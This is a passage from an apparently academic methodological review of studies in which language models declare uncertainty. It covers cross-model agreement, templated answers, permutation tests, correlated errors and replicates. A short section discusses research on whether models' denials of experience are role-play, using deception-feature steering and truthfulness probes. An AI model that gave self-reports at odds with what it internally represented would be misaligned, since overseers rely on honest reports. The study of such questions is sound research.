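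The severity and convergence tests reuse the answers that Mason already had. The other two needed 72 new answers, from Claude, DeepSeek and Llama.

The paper also describes what mere compliance would look like. The severities would be unrelated to the indeterminacy scores, the models would reuse generic descriptions across statements and treat tautologies the same as real uncertainties, and the themes would depend on the neutrosophic wording of the prompt. This description fits fixed boilerplate well, but it omits slot-filled templates, which produce a different description for each statement while following the same pattern.

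### The original authors' response

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache responded to Mason in May 2026 with a larger version of their study. They collected five answers per statement from each of the same four OpenAI models, for 100 in total, and published their prompts. Their ratings prompt uses the same wording as Mason's, so the wording can't explain why they found hyper-truth less often.

Their new averages show the identical-ratings problem again. The paradox statement averaged (0.120, 0.865, 0.370) and the stars statement averaged (0.160, 0.865, 0.280). The indeterminacy scores match to three decimal places, and the distance between the two sets is only 0.04 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.13. Individual models may have separated the statements better, since differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

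The pair also became more careful about what the ratings mean. They write that the prompt explicitly invites three independent scores, so the totals reflect both the model's view of the statement and "the model's compliance with the unconstrained format". For that reason, they do not treat hyper-truth as a hidden quantity observed inside the model. They say that separating the two influences would take experiments with varied prompts, which they did not attempt.

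This concession is about ratings, but it applies at least as strongly to declared losses, because Mason's prompt required models to declare them. The ratings prompt only allowed the scores to add up to more than 1, and a model could always decline by answering (0, 1, 0).

The paper says it can't separate belief from compliance, but an inference in its discussion of AI safety requires that separation. The paper suggests there that models already "know" that ethical dilemmas are conflicted, because they give both high truth and high falsity scores when the format allows it.

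### Later studies

In *Type-k Neutrosophic Sets*, a book also published in May 2026, Smarandache and Leyva-Vazquez gave Mason's declared-loss prompt to six models, ten times per statement. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Medium 3.1, Qwen3-235B and a DeepSeek chat model. Mason had used three of these, and Claude Sonnet 4 is older than the Claude model Mason used, so they repeated the test with more answers but did not test newer models. The average indeterminacy was again nearly the same for both statements, at 0.990 for the paradox and 0.953 for the stars.

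The book does not report new figures for word overlap. It takes Mason's and puts them into a combined measure of how far apart two answers are:

d = α × (distance between ratings) + β × (1 − J) + γ × (average contradiction)

Here the three weights add up to 1, and the last term measures how strongly the listed limitations oppose one another. With equal weights, a word overlap of 0.097 or less contributes at least 0.30 to the score, even if the ratings are identical. Smarandache and Leyva-Vazquez conclude that the Absorption problem comes from leaving out the last two terms. But a template filled in for two different topics would also have a low word overlap and score about 0.30, so the formula has the same weakness as the word count.

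Another change to the prompt worked better. It asked models to rate truth, indeterminacy and falsity separately for each aspect of a statement. The average falsity score for the paradox rose from 0.108 to 0.443, and the truth score for the stars rose from 0.098 to 0.194. The ratings therefore distinguished the statements better than before, although the book says only that the change reduces the problem.

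Work on newer models has focused on ratings. *Is the Ladder Measurable?*, an August 2026 preprint, tested a four-score version of the system, first on eight statements and then on 110 items with six frontier model families. No published study appears to have repeated Mason's comparison of vocabularies on newer models.

The original authors, Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache, did run one experiment with the kind of control that Mason's comparison lacks. *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026) studied a small, newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, using the Jacobian lens instead of asking the model for ratings. This tool translates a model's internal state partway through its computation into the words that the state makes the model more likely to produce. They measured the probability of supporting words such as "true", refuting words such as "myth", and hedging words such as "depends" and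 "maybe".

Some prompts stated a common myth as the user's belief and ended with "Based on my belief, the answer to whether … is". Hedging words were tens to thousands of times more probable after these prompts than after plain factual ones, such as those about the currency of Italy. This looked impressive at first, and the researchers took it as a sign of sustained uncertainty about the myths.

They then used the same sentence pattern with true beliefs, and the hedging was statistically indistinguishable at every layer of the model they analysed. The words "the answer to whether" had prompted "depends". Two other findings from the first round also turned out to come largely from the prompts' grammar.

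Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues found that a different measure, the balance between refuting and supporting words, survived the control. It leaned more towards refutation for false beliefs than for true ones. In another set of prompts, one source stated a fact and a second source either denied or confirmed it, in otherwise identical wording. The balance correctly identified 18 of the 20 denials and 17 of the 20 confirmations. The model's internal state did carry information about what it had read, but the amount of hedging was a poor measure of it.

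## When does agreement between models count as evidence of specific content?

A prompt's wording can produce hedges that look like doubts about the subject, so one model's declarations are hard to interpret alone. Mason therefore compared the models with one another. If five witnesses who have never met give the same account, the simplest explanation is that they saw the same thing. Likewise, if five companies' models list the same obstacles to judging a statement, perhaps those obstacles are real and the models detected them.

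Mason's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the lists were templated compliance, different models would produce either identical boilerplate or uncorrelated noise.
2. The five models produced neither.
3. The content of the lists is therefore specific to the statements.

Two findings support the second premise. First, the models agreed too much for their lists to be noise. Eight themes appeared in the answers of all five models, and the average Jaccard similarity between two models' themes was 0.450. (Two models that named eight themes each and had five in common would score 5/11, or about 0.45.) In Mason's permutation test, the probability of so much agreement by chance was below 0.0001, though that figure depends on how "chance" is defined. Second, no description appeared under more than one statement, so the lists weren't identical boilerplate.

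The themes also fit the statements. For the paradox, the models mentioned self-reference and the limits of two-valued truth. For the rain, they mentioned the future and the lack of evidence about it. For the stars, they mentioned the scope of the claim and the precision of any count.

The number of themes is unclear. Mason reports eight in the convergence test, but the later test with a different prompt uses ten "reference themes" from the same lists, two for each statement. Perhaps two of the ten were missing from at least one model's answers, but the paper doesn't explain the difference or how Mason assigned declarations to themes. Those assignments matter because counting "Formal system dependency" and "limits of two-valued truth" as the same theme changes how much the models appear to agree.

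The conclusion follows from the premises, and Mason's figures support the second premise. The first premise is false because it omits several ways models could agree without examining the statement.

### Templates that are neither identical nor random

Models from different companies could agree even if each company had its own boilerplate. Suppose one company's model always lists ambiguity, missing evidence and dependence on context, while another's always lists ambiguity, missing evidence and the choice of logical framework. They share two of four distinct themes, so their similarity is 0.5 for every statement, which is higher than Mason's 0.450, although neither list depends on the statement. The agreement between models therefore doesn't count against company-specific boilerplate, though the absence of repeated descriptions does to some extent.

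The models could also share templates that they fill in with details from the question. If both use "cannot verify X" and "definition of Y is unclear", both would say that nobody can verify the number of stars and that "universe" needs a definition. They would agree about the rain in the same way.

Finally, the models could agree because they choose themes from keywords in the statement. "Tomorrow" suggests uncertainty about the future, "number" suggests measurement, "tall" suggests a definition that depends on context, and "morally" suggests differing moral views. A program could look up each keyword in a table and print the matching theme, and five copies of it would agree perfectly. Its output would fit Mason's five statements, but it would also declare uncertainty about the future for "Tomorrow comes after today", which isn't uncertain.

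A study of a different task suggests how much agreement can come from superficial features. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance and kept the top fifth of each ranking. The sentences chosen by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 overlapped by 62.3%, but sentences picked at random with similar positions and lengths would have overlapped by 42.0%. About two thirds of the agreement could therefore have come from position and length alone.

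The remaining 20 percentage points were still far more than the 4 points for two human readers, who had highlighted passages for their own purposes. Selecting the models' sentences in the same way as the readers' halved that gap. The correction left real agreement, but much less than the raw figure. Mason's 0.450 has no similar correction for the agreement that the statements' wording alone would produce.

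### Why no description appears under two statements

Mason looked for reuse by comparing whole descriptions, counting two as a match only if they were identical. By this measure, the similarity was 0.000 for all ten pairs of statements.

A slot-filled template would give the same result, because its text changes with the topic. For example, "inability to verify the number of stars" and "inability to verify tomorrow's weather" come from one template but don't match as strings. Even fixed boilerplate could go undetected if the model reworded it slightly, for example from "ambiguity of language" to "language is ambiguous".

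Of the 417 declarations, 324 were distinct and 93 (22%) repeated an earlier description, always for the same statement. The paper doesn't report how many of these repeats came from different models rather than from one model repeating itself across its five repetitions. If nearly all came from single models, exact matching would find almost no agreement between models on the same statement, even though they shared many themes. It would then also be a poor way to detect descriptions reused between statements.

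Mason therefore used a lenient measure (shared themes) to find agreement and a strict one (exact wording) to rule out reuse. The result might have been different with one measure for both. The models might hardly have agreed at all if agreement had required the same wording, and they might have repeated themselves a good deal if a shared theme had counted as reuse. For example, Mason associates the theme of empirical access with the rain, but Mistral's first declaration about the stars was their "empirical unknowability", which sounds like the same theme.

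One remedy is to replace the topic words with a placeholder before comparing the descriptions, so that both invented examples become "inability to verify [topic]". Another is to hide the topic words and have someone sort the declarations by stated reason, using one set of themes for all the statements.

### Comparing models and statements together

A fair test applies the same similarity measure to four kinds of pairs. The two lists in a pair can come from the same model or different models, and can be about the same statement or different ones. When both the model and the statement are the same, the lists come from separate repetitions. The table shows how similar each kind of pair should be under each interpretation of the lists.

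| Reading | Same model, same statement | Same model, different statements | Different models, same statement | Different models, different statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Boilerplate common to all models | High | High | High | High |
| Boilerplate peculiar to each vendor | High | High | Low or medium | Equally low or medium |
| Shared slot-filled template, topic words included | High | Medium | High | Medium |
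| Shared slot-filled template, topic words removed | High | High | High | High |
| Themes read off keywords | High | Low | High | Low |
| Apt comments on the statement | High | Low | High | Low |
| Reports of each model's own limits | High | Varies | Low, if the limits differ | Low |

The last two columns give a simple measure of how far the lists depend on the statement:

specificity = (similarity between different models on the same statement) − (similarity between different models on different statements)

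For the two invented companies with their own boilerplate, specificity is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as it should be. Both terms compare different models, so a model's tendency to repeat its own phrases can't affect the result.

Specificity is Mason's 0.450 minus the similarity between different models' themes across different statements. If that similarity were 0.40, specificity would be only 0.05, and if it were 0.05, specificity would be 0.40. The higher specificity seems more likely because the ten reference themes include two for each statement, and no statements share a theme. But if Mason chose separate themes for each statement, the similarity across statements would automatically be zero, however similar the models' reasons were.

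The table also implies that strong agreement between models is, if anything, evidence against the lists describing the models themselves. Models with different gaps in their knowledge should give different honest accounts of those gaps. We would expect strong agreement if the lists were comments on the statement.

### What the four comparisons look like in practice

Two papers together give figures for all four kinds of pairs on another task, answering open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models. It converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way. *How Strong Is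 the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and added the comparisons missing from the first paper.

| | Same request | Different requests |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Usually above 0.8 | 0.111 |
| Different models | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.109 |

Specificity is therefore between about 0.60 and 0.71. When the requests differ, two answers from the same model are only 0.002 more similar than answers from two different models, so a model's own style hardly matters.

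Most of this similarity comes from the shared topic, not from shared ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as one that called time a river and one that called it a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Two answers to one request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, and this alone raises the similarity most of the way from 0.11 to the figures in the table.

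Some convergence on ideas remained. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The idea labels also suggest convergence. In a new set of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowdworkers but suspected most submissions came from language models.

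Mason suggests embeddings as a better measure than word counts. Embeddings would recognise paraphrases, but two lists about the stars would also score highly just for sharing a topic, even if one contained apt reasons and the other came from a template. Adding the earlier statement about grains of sand would help separate shared reasons from a shared topic.

### How models can agree without judging independently

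Even if the models' answers were highly specific to the question, their agreement would not be independent evidence, because all large models learn from much of the same public writing. Many articles about the famous paradox "This sentence is false" cover self-reference and two-valued truth. If five models repeat what is in those articles, their agreement adds little to what we could learn from one article.

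Models are also trained on one another's answers. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate answers written by an existing one. The new model can pick up the old one's habits along with its knowledge, including the kinds of caveat it tends to give. This can also happen by accident, when people post a chatbot's answers online and another developer collects them as training text.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or contamination by other models' output may explain the similarity they found, but they couldn't check this because companies keep training details private. DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise phone cases. Mason's five models include DeepSeek V3 and a different Qwen model, so at least two of the five may be poor choices for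 a test that needs independent models.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, searched the training data of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, for statements in which an AI denies being conscious. The denials were almost absent from the text used in the first stage of training but common in the example dialogues used later. Those dialogues came to roughly 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in the first stage. OLMo's dialogues were a variant of a published collection that any developer can reuse. A few thousand similar dialogues in several companies' training data could plausibly give their models the same caveat, though Šekrst's evidence covers only models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

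Wrong answers are useful for finding habits that models share, because agreement on right answers may only reflect that both models know the facts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected from random choices among the wrong answers) and 42.3% of the time on the other (12.7% expected). Models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

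Random choice sets a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and unrelated models may choose the same one. But this is unlikely to explain all the agreement. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

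Later studies of newer models found the same pattern. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that preserved how often each model gave each wrong answer. GPT-4.1 still shared more wrong answers than expected with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The excess for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant, but that comparison had only 12 questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

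The effect of correlated errors is easy to calculate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same claims. The chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept a given false claim only 1% of the time. Using one method of reading judgements from the models' internal states, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Those correlations raise the figure to 4.2% and 3.3%. Choosing models from different families, as Mason did, helps a little, but it leaves the pair much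 further from independence than from an ordinary pair of relatives.

Models may agree for reasons other than shared training. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that pairs of models from different countries agreed about important sentences slightly more than pairs from the same country, the opposite of what one would expect if national differences in training text mattered much. They also found that two models from 2026 agreed about three times as much as two from 2024, after the correction for position and length. These figures are consistent with newer models agreeing more because they are better at the task or because more of their training text came from other models.

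A declaration of uncertainty can be specific even when the models share training, just as a stated confidence can still be informative. If all five models learned from the same article that the paradox involves self-reference, their lists could still be specific to the statement, but they wouldn't count as five separate judgements that the point is correct or important.

### Agreement about subjective experience

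Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) make a similar inference from agreement in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, a prominent study of consciousness claims. They gave seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models a prompt that began a "self-referential feedback loop" and told them to "focus on any focus itself", then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. The models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Six of the seven almost never reported one after any of the three control prompts, but Claude 4 Opus often did after two of them.

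In another experiment, the researchers asked each model to describe its current state in exactly five adjectives, and compared the answers' embeddings.

| Prompt before the adjectives | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Focus on focus itself | 0.657 |
| Write a history of the Roman Empire | 0.628 |
| Generate ideas about consciousness | 0.587 |
| No earlier prompt | 0.603 |

Berg and colleagues argue that the three companies trained their models independently, with different texts and methods, so models that were merely producing a suitable story should have produced different ones. They take the agreement as a sign that the models may settle into a shared state. Like Mason's argument, this one rests mainly on the premise that different models would diverge if they had nothing real to report.

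The convergence is smaller than this suggests. Most of the similarity was present after the control prompts too, and the Roman history prompt came within 0.03 of the self-referential prompt. The average also includes pairs of answers from the same model. The 9,591 pairs are all the pairs among 139 answers (139 × 138 / 2), and with about 20 answers per model, roughly 14% compare a model with itself. If the self-referential prompt made each model repeat itself more, the average would rise without any increase in agreement between different companies' models. A rise of about 0.2 in similarity within models could explain the gap with the Roman history prompt. Explaining the gap with the consciousness prompt would take a rise of about 0.5, which is unlikely.

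The prompt's wording better explains much of the rest. It mentions focus several times and tells the model to stay with "the present state", so "focused" and "present" are obvious adjectives to choose. None of the controls is equally suggestive. A closer control would use similar language to ask the models to concentrate on something else, such as a candle flame, and then request the five adjectives.

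The models could also draw on a large shared body of human writing about meditation and the experience of attention, and Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the models might be imitating such writing without representing it as a performance. The models' denials of experience in the study's controls were also very similar, and Berg and colleagues attribute these to "fine-tuned disclaimer scripts". If so, training could presumably make affirmations similar across the three companies' models too, which is another reason to doubt that their agreement indicates a real state.

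Šekrst argues that if developers trained a model to affirm or deny that it is conscious, its statement is not evidence either way. Šekrst cites work by DeTure that found denial to be a stable pattern across 115 models from more than 25 providers. If agreement alone counted as evidence, that pattern would be much stronger evidence than seven models agreeing on a few adjectives.

Berg and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on agreement between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, they identified internal features associated with deception and role-play. After the self-referential prompt, the model said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. They suggest that models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences.

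*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) tests this more directly, on eight open models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families. Kaiser and Enderby trained classifiers to predict the true answer to a question from a model's internal activity. The training questions had known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. Some prompts told the model to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth, so the classifiers learned to separate the model's answer from what it apparently represented as true. The models answered that humans were conscious and that they themselves were not, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful.

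The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Kaiser and Enderby asked their questions without the self-referential prompt, and they point out that changing the deception features might give a model a different belief about itself instead of revealing one it already had. Running their classifiers on a model during the self-referential prompt would help separate these possibilities and be more informative than finding more models that choose the same adjectives.

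## What can a permutation test of that agreement show?

The average similarity of 0.450 between Mason's models needs a baseline. Mason supplied one with a permutation test, which compares an observed figure with those calculated after shuffling the data's labels. The p-value was below 0.0001. How much this tells us depends on which labels Mason shuffled, which Mason doesn't specify in the paper.

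### From a similarity score to a p-value

Suppose two models have each listed limitations for several statements, and a researcher has sorted the limitations into themes. A permutation test then takes five steps:

1. The researcher chooses a statistic, a single number that should be high if the lists depend on the statements. A natural choice is the Jaccard similarity between the two models' themes for the same statement, averaged over all the statements.
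2. The researcher states a null hypothesis, the duller explanation that the test tries to rule out. Here it is that each model's lists have no connection with the statements they answer.
3. The researcher works out which labels the null hypothesis makes interchangeable. If it is true, Mistral could just as easily have written its list about the stars in response to the rain, so those two lists can trade labels.
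4. The researcher shuffles the statement labels on one model's lists, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this m times.
5. The researcher counts the shuffles that match or beat the observed value. If there are b of them, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the real arrangement, which under the null hypothesis is one of the ways the labels could have fallen. Without them, a researcher who ran 20 shuffles and found none that matched or beat the observed value would report p = 0, as if chance could never produce the result. Adding them makes the lowest possible value 1/21, or about 0.048. A value below 0.0001 takes at least 10,000 shuffles, even if none of them match or beat the observed value. When there are only a few possible arrangements, the researcher can list them all, and p is the share of them, including the real one, that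 match or beat the observed value.

A small p-value means that uninformative labels would rarely produce so much agreement. It isn't the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it doesn't measure how strong the agreement is.

A permutation test suits these data because the similarities between pairs of models are not independent. Five models form ten pairs, so if a researcher combines each model's repetitions into one list per statement, five statements give 25 lists and 50 similarities. One unusual list lowers four of those similarities at once. A test that treated all 50 as independent would overstate the strength of the evidence, but shuffling whole lists and recalculating every pair preserves the dependence.

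### Random themes or shuffled statements?

Suppose two models always declare the same two themes, say ambiguity and missing evidence, whatever the statement. A researcher tests them on three statements with ten possible themes. The models' declarations are pure boilerplate, so a good test of specificity should detect none.

One possible null hypothesis is that the models choose their themes at random. There are 45 ways to choose two themes from ten, so the chance that the second model picks the same pair as the first is 1/45 for each statement. The chance that it does so for all three is

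(1/45)³ ≈ 0.00001

The result is overwhelming evidence that these models' choices aren't random, but their agreement has nothing to do with the statements.

Suppose the researcher shuffles the statement labels instead. Each model's three lists are identical, so every arrangement gives a similarity of 1, the same as the observed value, and p = 1. The same data give a p-value of 0.00001 or 1, depending only on how the researcher defines chance.

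Two other shuffles are possible. The table gives the result of each for these boilerplate models.

| What the researcher randomises | Null hypothesis | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of themes | Each list is a random selection of themes | 0.00001 |
| Single themes, moved between one model's lists | A theme has no connection with the statement or with the rest of its list | 0.4 |
| Whole lists, moved between statements | Lists have no connection with statements | 1 |
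| Model names, swapped within a statement | It doesn't matter which model wrote which list | 1 |

Moving single themes is risky because it breaks up the lists. The second model has three copies of each theme, and only 8 of the 20 ways to assign them give every statement one of each, which is where the 0.4 comes from. With ten statements, the same calculation gives about 0.006, so with enough statements this test too would make boilerplate look like specific content. Swapping model names within a statement is useless because it compares the same lists as before, so the average can't change and p is always 1.

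Moving whole lists between statements is therefore the right test for Mason's question. Company-specific boilerplate would also get p = 1, even though it could produce a similarity of 0.5 on every statement. But a small p-value rules out only lists that are unconnected with the statements. A program that looked up keywords such as "tomorrow" in a table would pass easily, as would a slot-filled template if the themes included the topic words.

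In one audio study, shuffling changed the meaning of an overlap. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, trained models to predict how stirring listeners would find a sound from measurements of the audio, such as how quickly its timbre changes. They listed the 20 measurements that mattered most to each of three models, and four appeared on all three lists. If each list had been drawn at random from the study's 122 basic measurements, the three would have shared about half a measurement on average, and four or more only about 0.1% of the time.

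But Zhang and Yao shuffled the listeners' ratings and retrained the models 20 times. The models trained on shuffled ratings shared an average of 3.75 measurements. The p-value for the real overlap was 0.381, which is 8/21, so seven of the 20 shuffles must have given an overlap of four or more. The shuffling had destroyed the information in the ratings. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models' predictions scored 0.936 with the real ratings and averaged 0.496 with the shuffled ones.

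The three models' agreement came from something other than how people respond to sound. The models may all have favoured certain measurements, or fitted the same accidental patterns in each set of shuffled ratings. Zhang and Yao concluded that they couldn't use the overlap to tell signal from noise, and based no claim on it.

Mason's five models could share themes for similarly uninteresting reasons, so it matters whether the figure of 0.0001 came from random themes or from shuffled lists. The paper's description of its released material doesn't show which was used. It covers two programs, one with the prompts and one that runs the experiment, and six data files, but mentions neither a permutation test nor the themes Mason assigned to each declaration.

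### A strong effect with a weak p-value

Shuffling whole lists can also miss agreement that depends on the statements. For example, model A might declare two themes for each of three statements, and model B might declare the same two plus ambiguity.

| Statement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Paradox | self-reference, two-valued truth | self-reference, two-valued truth, ambiguity |
| Stars | access, scope | access, scope, ambiguity |
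| Rain | time, access | time, access, ambiguity |

"Access" here means a lack of empirical access, which applies to both the stars and the rain. For each statement, the two models' lists share two of three distinct themes, so their similarity is 2/3. Model A's list for the stars and model B's list for the rain share one of four distinct themes, so their similarity is 1/4. The similarity is also 1/4 between A's list for the rain and B's list for the stars. The lists for the paradox share no themes with the lists for the other two statements.

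There are only six ways to assign the three statement labels to model B's lists.

| Arrangement of model B's lists | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.667 |
| Stars and rain swapped | 0.389 |
| Paradox and stars swapped | 0.222 |
| Paradox and rain swapped | 0.222 |
| All three moved, one way round | 0.083 |
| All three moved, the other way round | 0.083 |

The correct arrangement is by far the best, but it is one of only six, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. By the usual standard of 0.05, the researcher would have to report no significant evidence that the lists depend on the statements, although the table clearly shows that they do.

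The size of the effect is more informative than the p-value here. The specificity measure from the crossed comparison gives 0.667 − 0.083 = 0.58, which is high. The two kinds of evidence are closely related, because the average over all possible shuffles includes some lists that land on the correct statement by luck. With n statements, each list does so 1/n of the time, which gives

observed similarity − shuffled average = specificity × (n − 1)/n

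In this example, the shuffled average is 0.278, and 0.667 − 0.278 = 0.389, which is two thirds of 0.583. Publishing the shuffled average along with the p-value therefore lets readers work out the specificity. Mason's paper would be much easier to interpret if it included the shuffled average, because a p-value below 0.0001 is compatible with either high or low specificity.

Zhang and Yao also found the opposite combination, a very small p-value with an unreliable effect. They added sudden sounds to 80 recordings, which should make a recording seem less calm, and checked how their models' predictions changed. The average change was significant for both the model trained on music (p = 0.001) and the one trained on environmental sounds (p = 0.0008). But the prediction moved the intended way for only 50% of the recordings with the music model and 59% with the other, when chance would give 50%.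 They reported the average shift but based no further claims on it. Agreement between language models could be just as uneven. If all five gave nearly identical lists for the paradox and dissimilar ones for everything else, the average agreement might still be significant.

### The limit set by the number of statements

The p-value of 1/6 was the lowest the three-statement test could produce. Two models and n statements give n! arrangements (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so p can't be lower than 1/n!. With more models, a researcher can hold one model's labels fixed and shuffle each of the others separately, which multiplies the number of arrangements.

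| Statements | Smallest p, two models | Smallest p, five models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.000003 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.000000005 |
| 8 | 0.00002 | Far smaller |

Researchers should check this limit before collecting any data. Zhang and Yao report that they didn't do so in an earlier version of their analysis. They had edited recordings at four strengths, averaged the predictions at each strength, and calculated the rank correlation between the four averages and edit strength. Four averages can fall in 24 orders, and the two most extreme are perfectly rising and perfectly falling, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. Even the edit that gave a perfect correlation of 1.000 couldn't have been significant. They replaced the test with one that used a separate slope for each of the 80 recordings.

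Mason had five statements, which can be arranged in 120 ways when comparing two models. The smallest possible p-value is then about 0.008, so the reported figure can't have come from matching two models' whole lists. It could easily have come from comparing all five models, because shuffling four of the lists independently gives 120⁴ arrangements, or about 207 million. It could also have come from random themes or from shuffling single declarations, so the figure does little to identify which test Mason used.

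The 207 million arrangements all rearrange the same five statements: the paradox, the stars, John's height, the lie and the rain. A tiny p-value can show that the match between lists and statements is no accident for these five, but not that the models would do the same for a sixth. Adding models lowers the p-value but gives no evidence about other statements. Few people would generalise from two statements, yet ten models tested on only two would allow 2⁹ = 512 arrangements and could reach p = 0.002.

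To draw conclusions about statements in general, a researcher has to treat the statement as the thing sampled. A rough way to do this is to calculate specificity separately for each of the five statements and work out how often all five values would be positive by chance. If positive and negative values were equally likely, this would happen 1/32 of the time, which gives p = 0.03. That is reasonable evidence, but much weaker than p = 0.0001.

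If only 55% of statements of this kind produced specific lists, all five statements in a random sample would do so about 5% of the time. So a perfect score on five statements is compatible with the effect being absent for nearly half of all statements. These five also weren't chosen at random. The original study picked each one as a clear example of a different kind of uncertainty, which probably makes it easier for a model to say something distinctive about each.

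### Repetitions are not new statements

Mason's 125 answers include repetitions, and using all of them instead of 25, one for each model and statement, shouldn't change the p-value much. If it does, the researcher has probably shuffled the wrong things.

Suppose two models each respond to two statements, and both declare self-reference for the paradox and lack of access for the stars. The labels can be arranged in only two ways, so p = 1/2, and the test is too weak to distinguish this agreement from chance. Now suppose the researcher asks each question five times and gets the same answers every time. If the researcher shuffles the labels on the second model's ten answers as though they were separate items, there are 252 ways to label five as "paradox" and five as "stars". Only one gives perfect agreement, so p falls to 1/252, or about 0.004, although the models have only repeated their answers.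 The correct procedure keeps all five repetitions of a question together when the labels are shuffled, so p stays at 1/2.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, recommend naming a study's units and replicates before making any comparison, which helps avoid this mistake. Units are the things a study measures, and replicates are the repeated measurements it averages over. In their work on benchmarks, the questions are the units and different wordings of the prompt are the replicates. In Mason's study, the statements are the units and the repetitions are the replicates.

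Replicates are still useful because they make each measurement more reliable. Li and Ni use a standard formula for the reliability of an average of K replicates:

r_K = K r₁ / (1 + (K − 1) r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of one repetition, meaning the share of the differences between units that isn't noise. If one repetition has a reliability of 0.5, an average of five has a reliability of 0.83, and an average of a hundred has 0.99. Averaging a hundred repetitions would therefore measure very accurately what a model declares about the stars, but it wouldn't show what the model declares about other topics.

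Li and Ni also keep settings separate when they change the question. On a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples, but trailed by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen a lead of 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Similarly, if a study collects lists under several prompts, a permutation test should shuffle labels only within each prompt. Otherwise, a difference between prompts could be mistaken for a difference between statements.

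The original study of neutrosophic ratings shows how much repetitions can matter. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache tested whether hyper-truth was more common for some kinds of statement than for others and found p = 0.023. Their test used 100 ratings, five for each of 20 combinations of model and statement, and they note that the repetitions are not independent items.

A rough correction divides their test statistic (a chi-square of 11.32) by 1 + (5 − 1)r, where r is the correlation between repetitions.

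| Correlation between repetitions | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

A correlation of 0.05 is enough to make the result non-significant. The true correlation is probably much higher, since models at this temperature often repeat a rating exactly, as Claude and DeepSeek did for the paradox in Mason's study. The test also uses only one statement for each kind of uncertainty, so a difference between kinds could be due to the particular sentences used.

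Mason cautions that five repetitions are too few for confirmatory tests under strict independence assumptions and that readers should treat the paper's statistical tests as exploratory. Readers could easily miss this caveat, though, because a figure of p < 0.0001 doesn't look exploratory.

Different models' answers to one question aren't independent either, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for another. Yang and Wang (2026) handle this well in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*. They gave language models physically impossible engineering problems, such as a beam with more load than it could carry, and checked whether the models rejected them. One experiment compared asking for a single verdict on the whole problem ("solved" or "cannot solve") with asking for a verdict on each quantity the model had to calculate.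 Two models attempted each of 40 impossible designs in both formats, with a reference sheet that stated the physical limit. They rejected 79 of 80 with the single verdict and 80 of 80 with separate verdicts.

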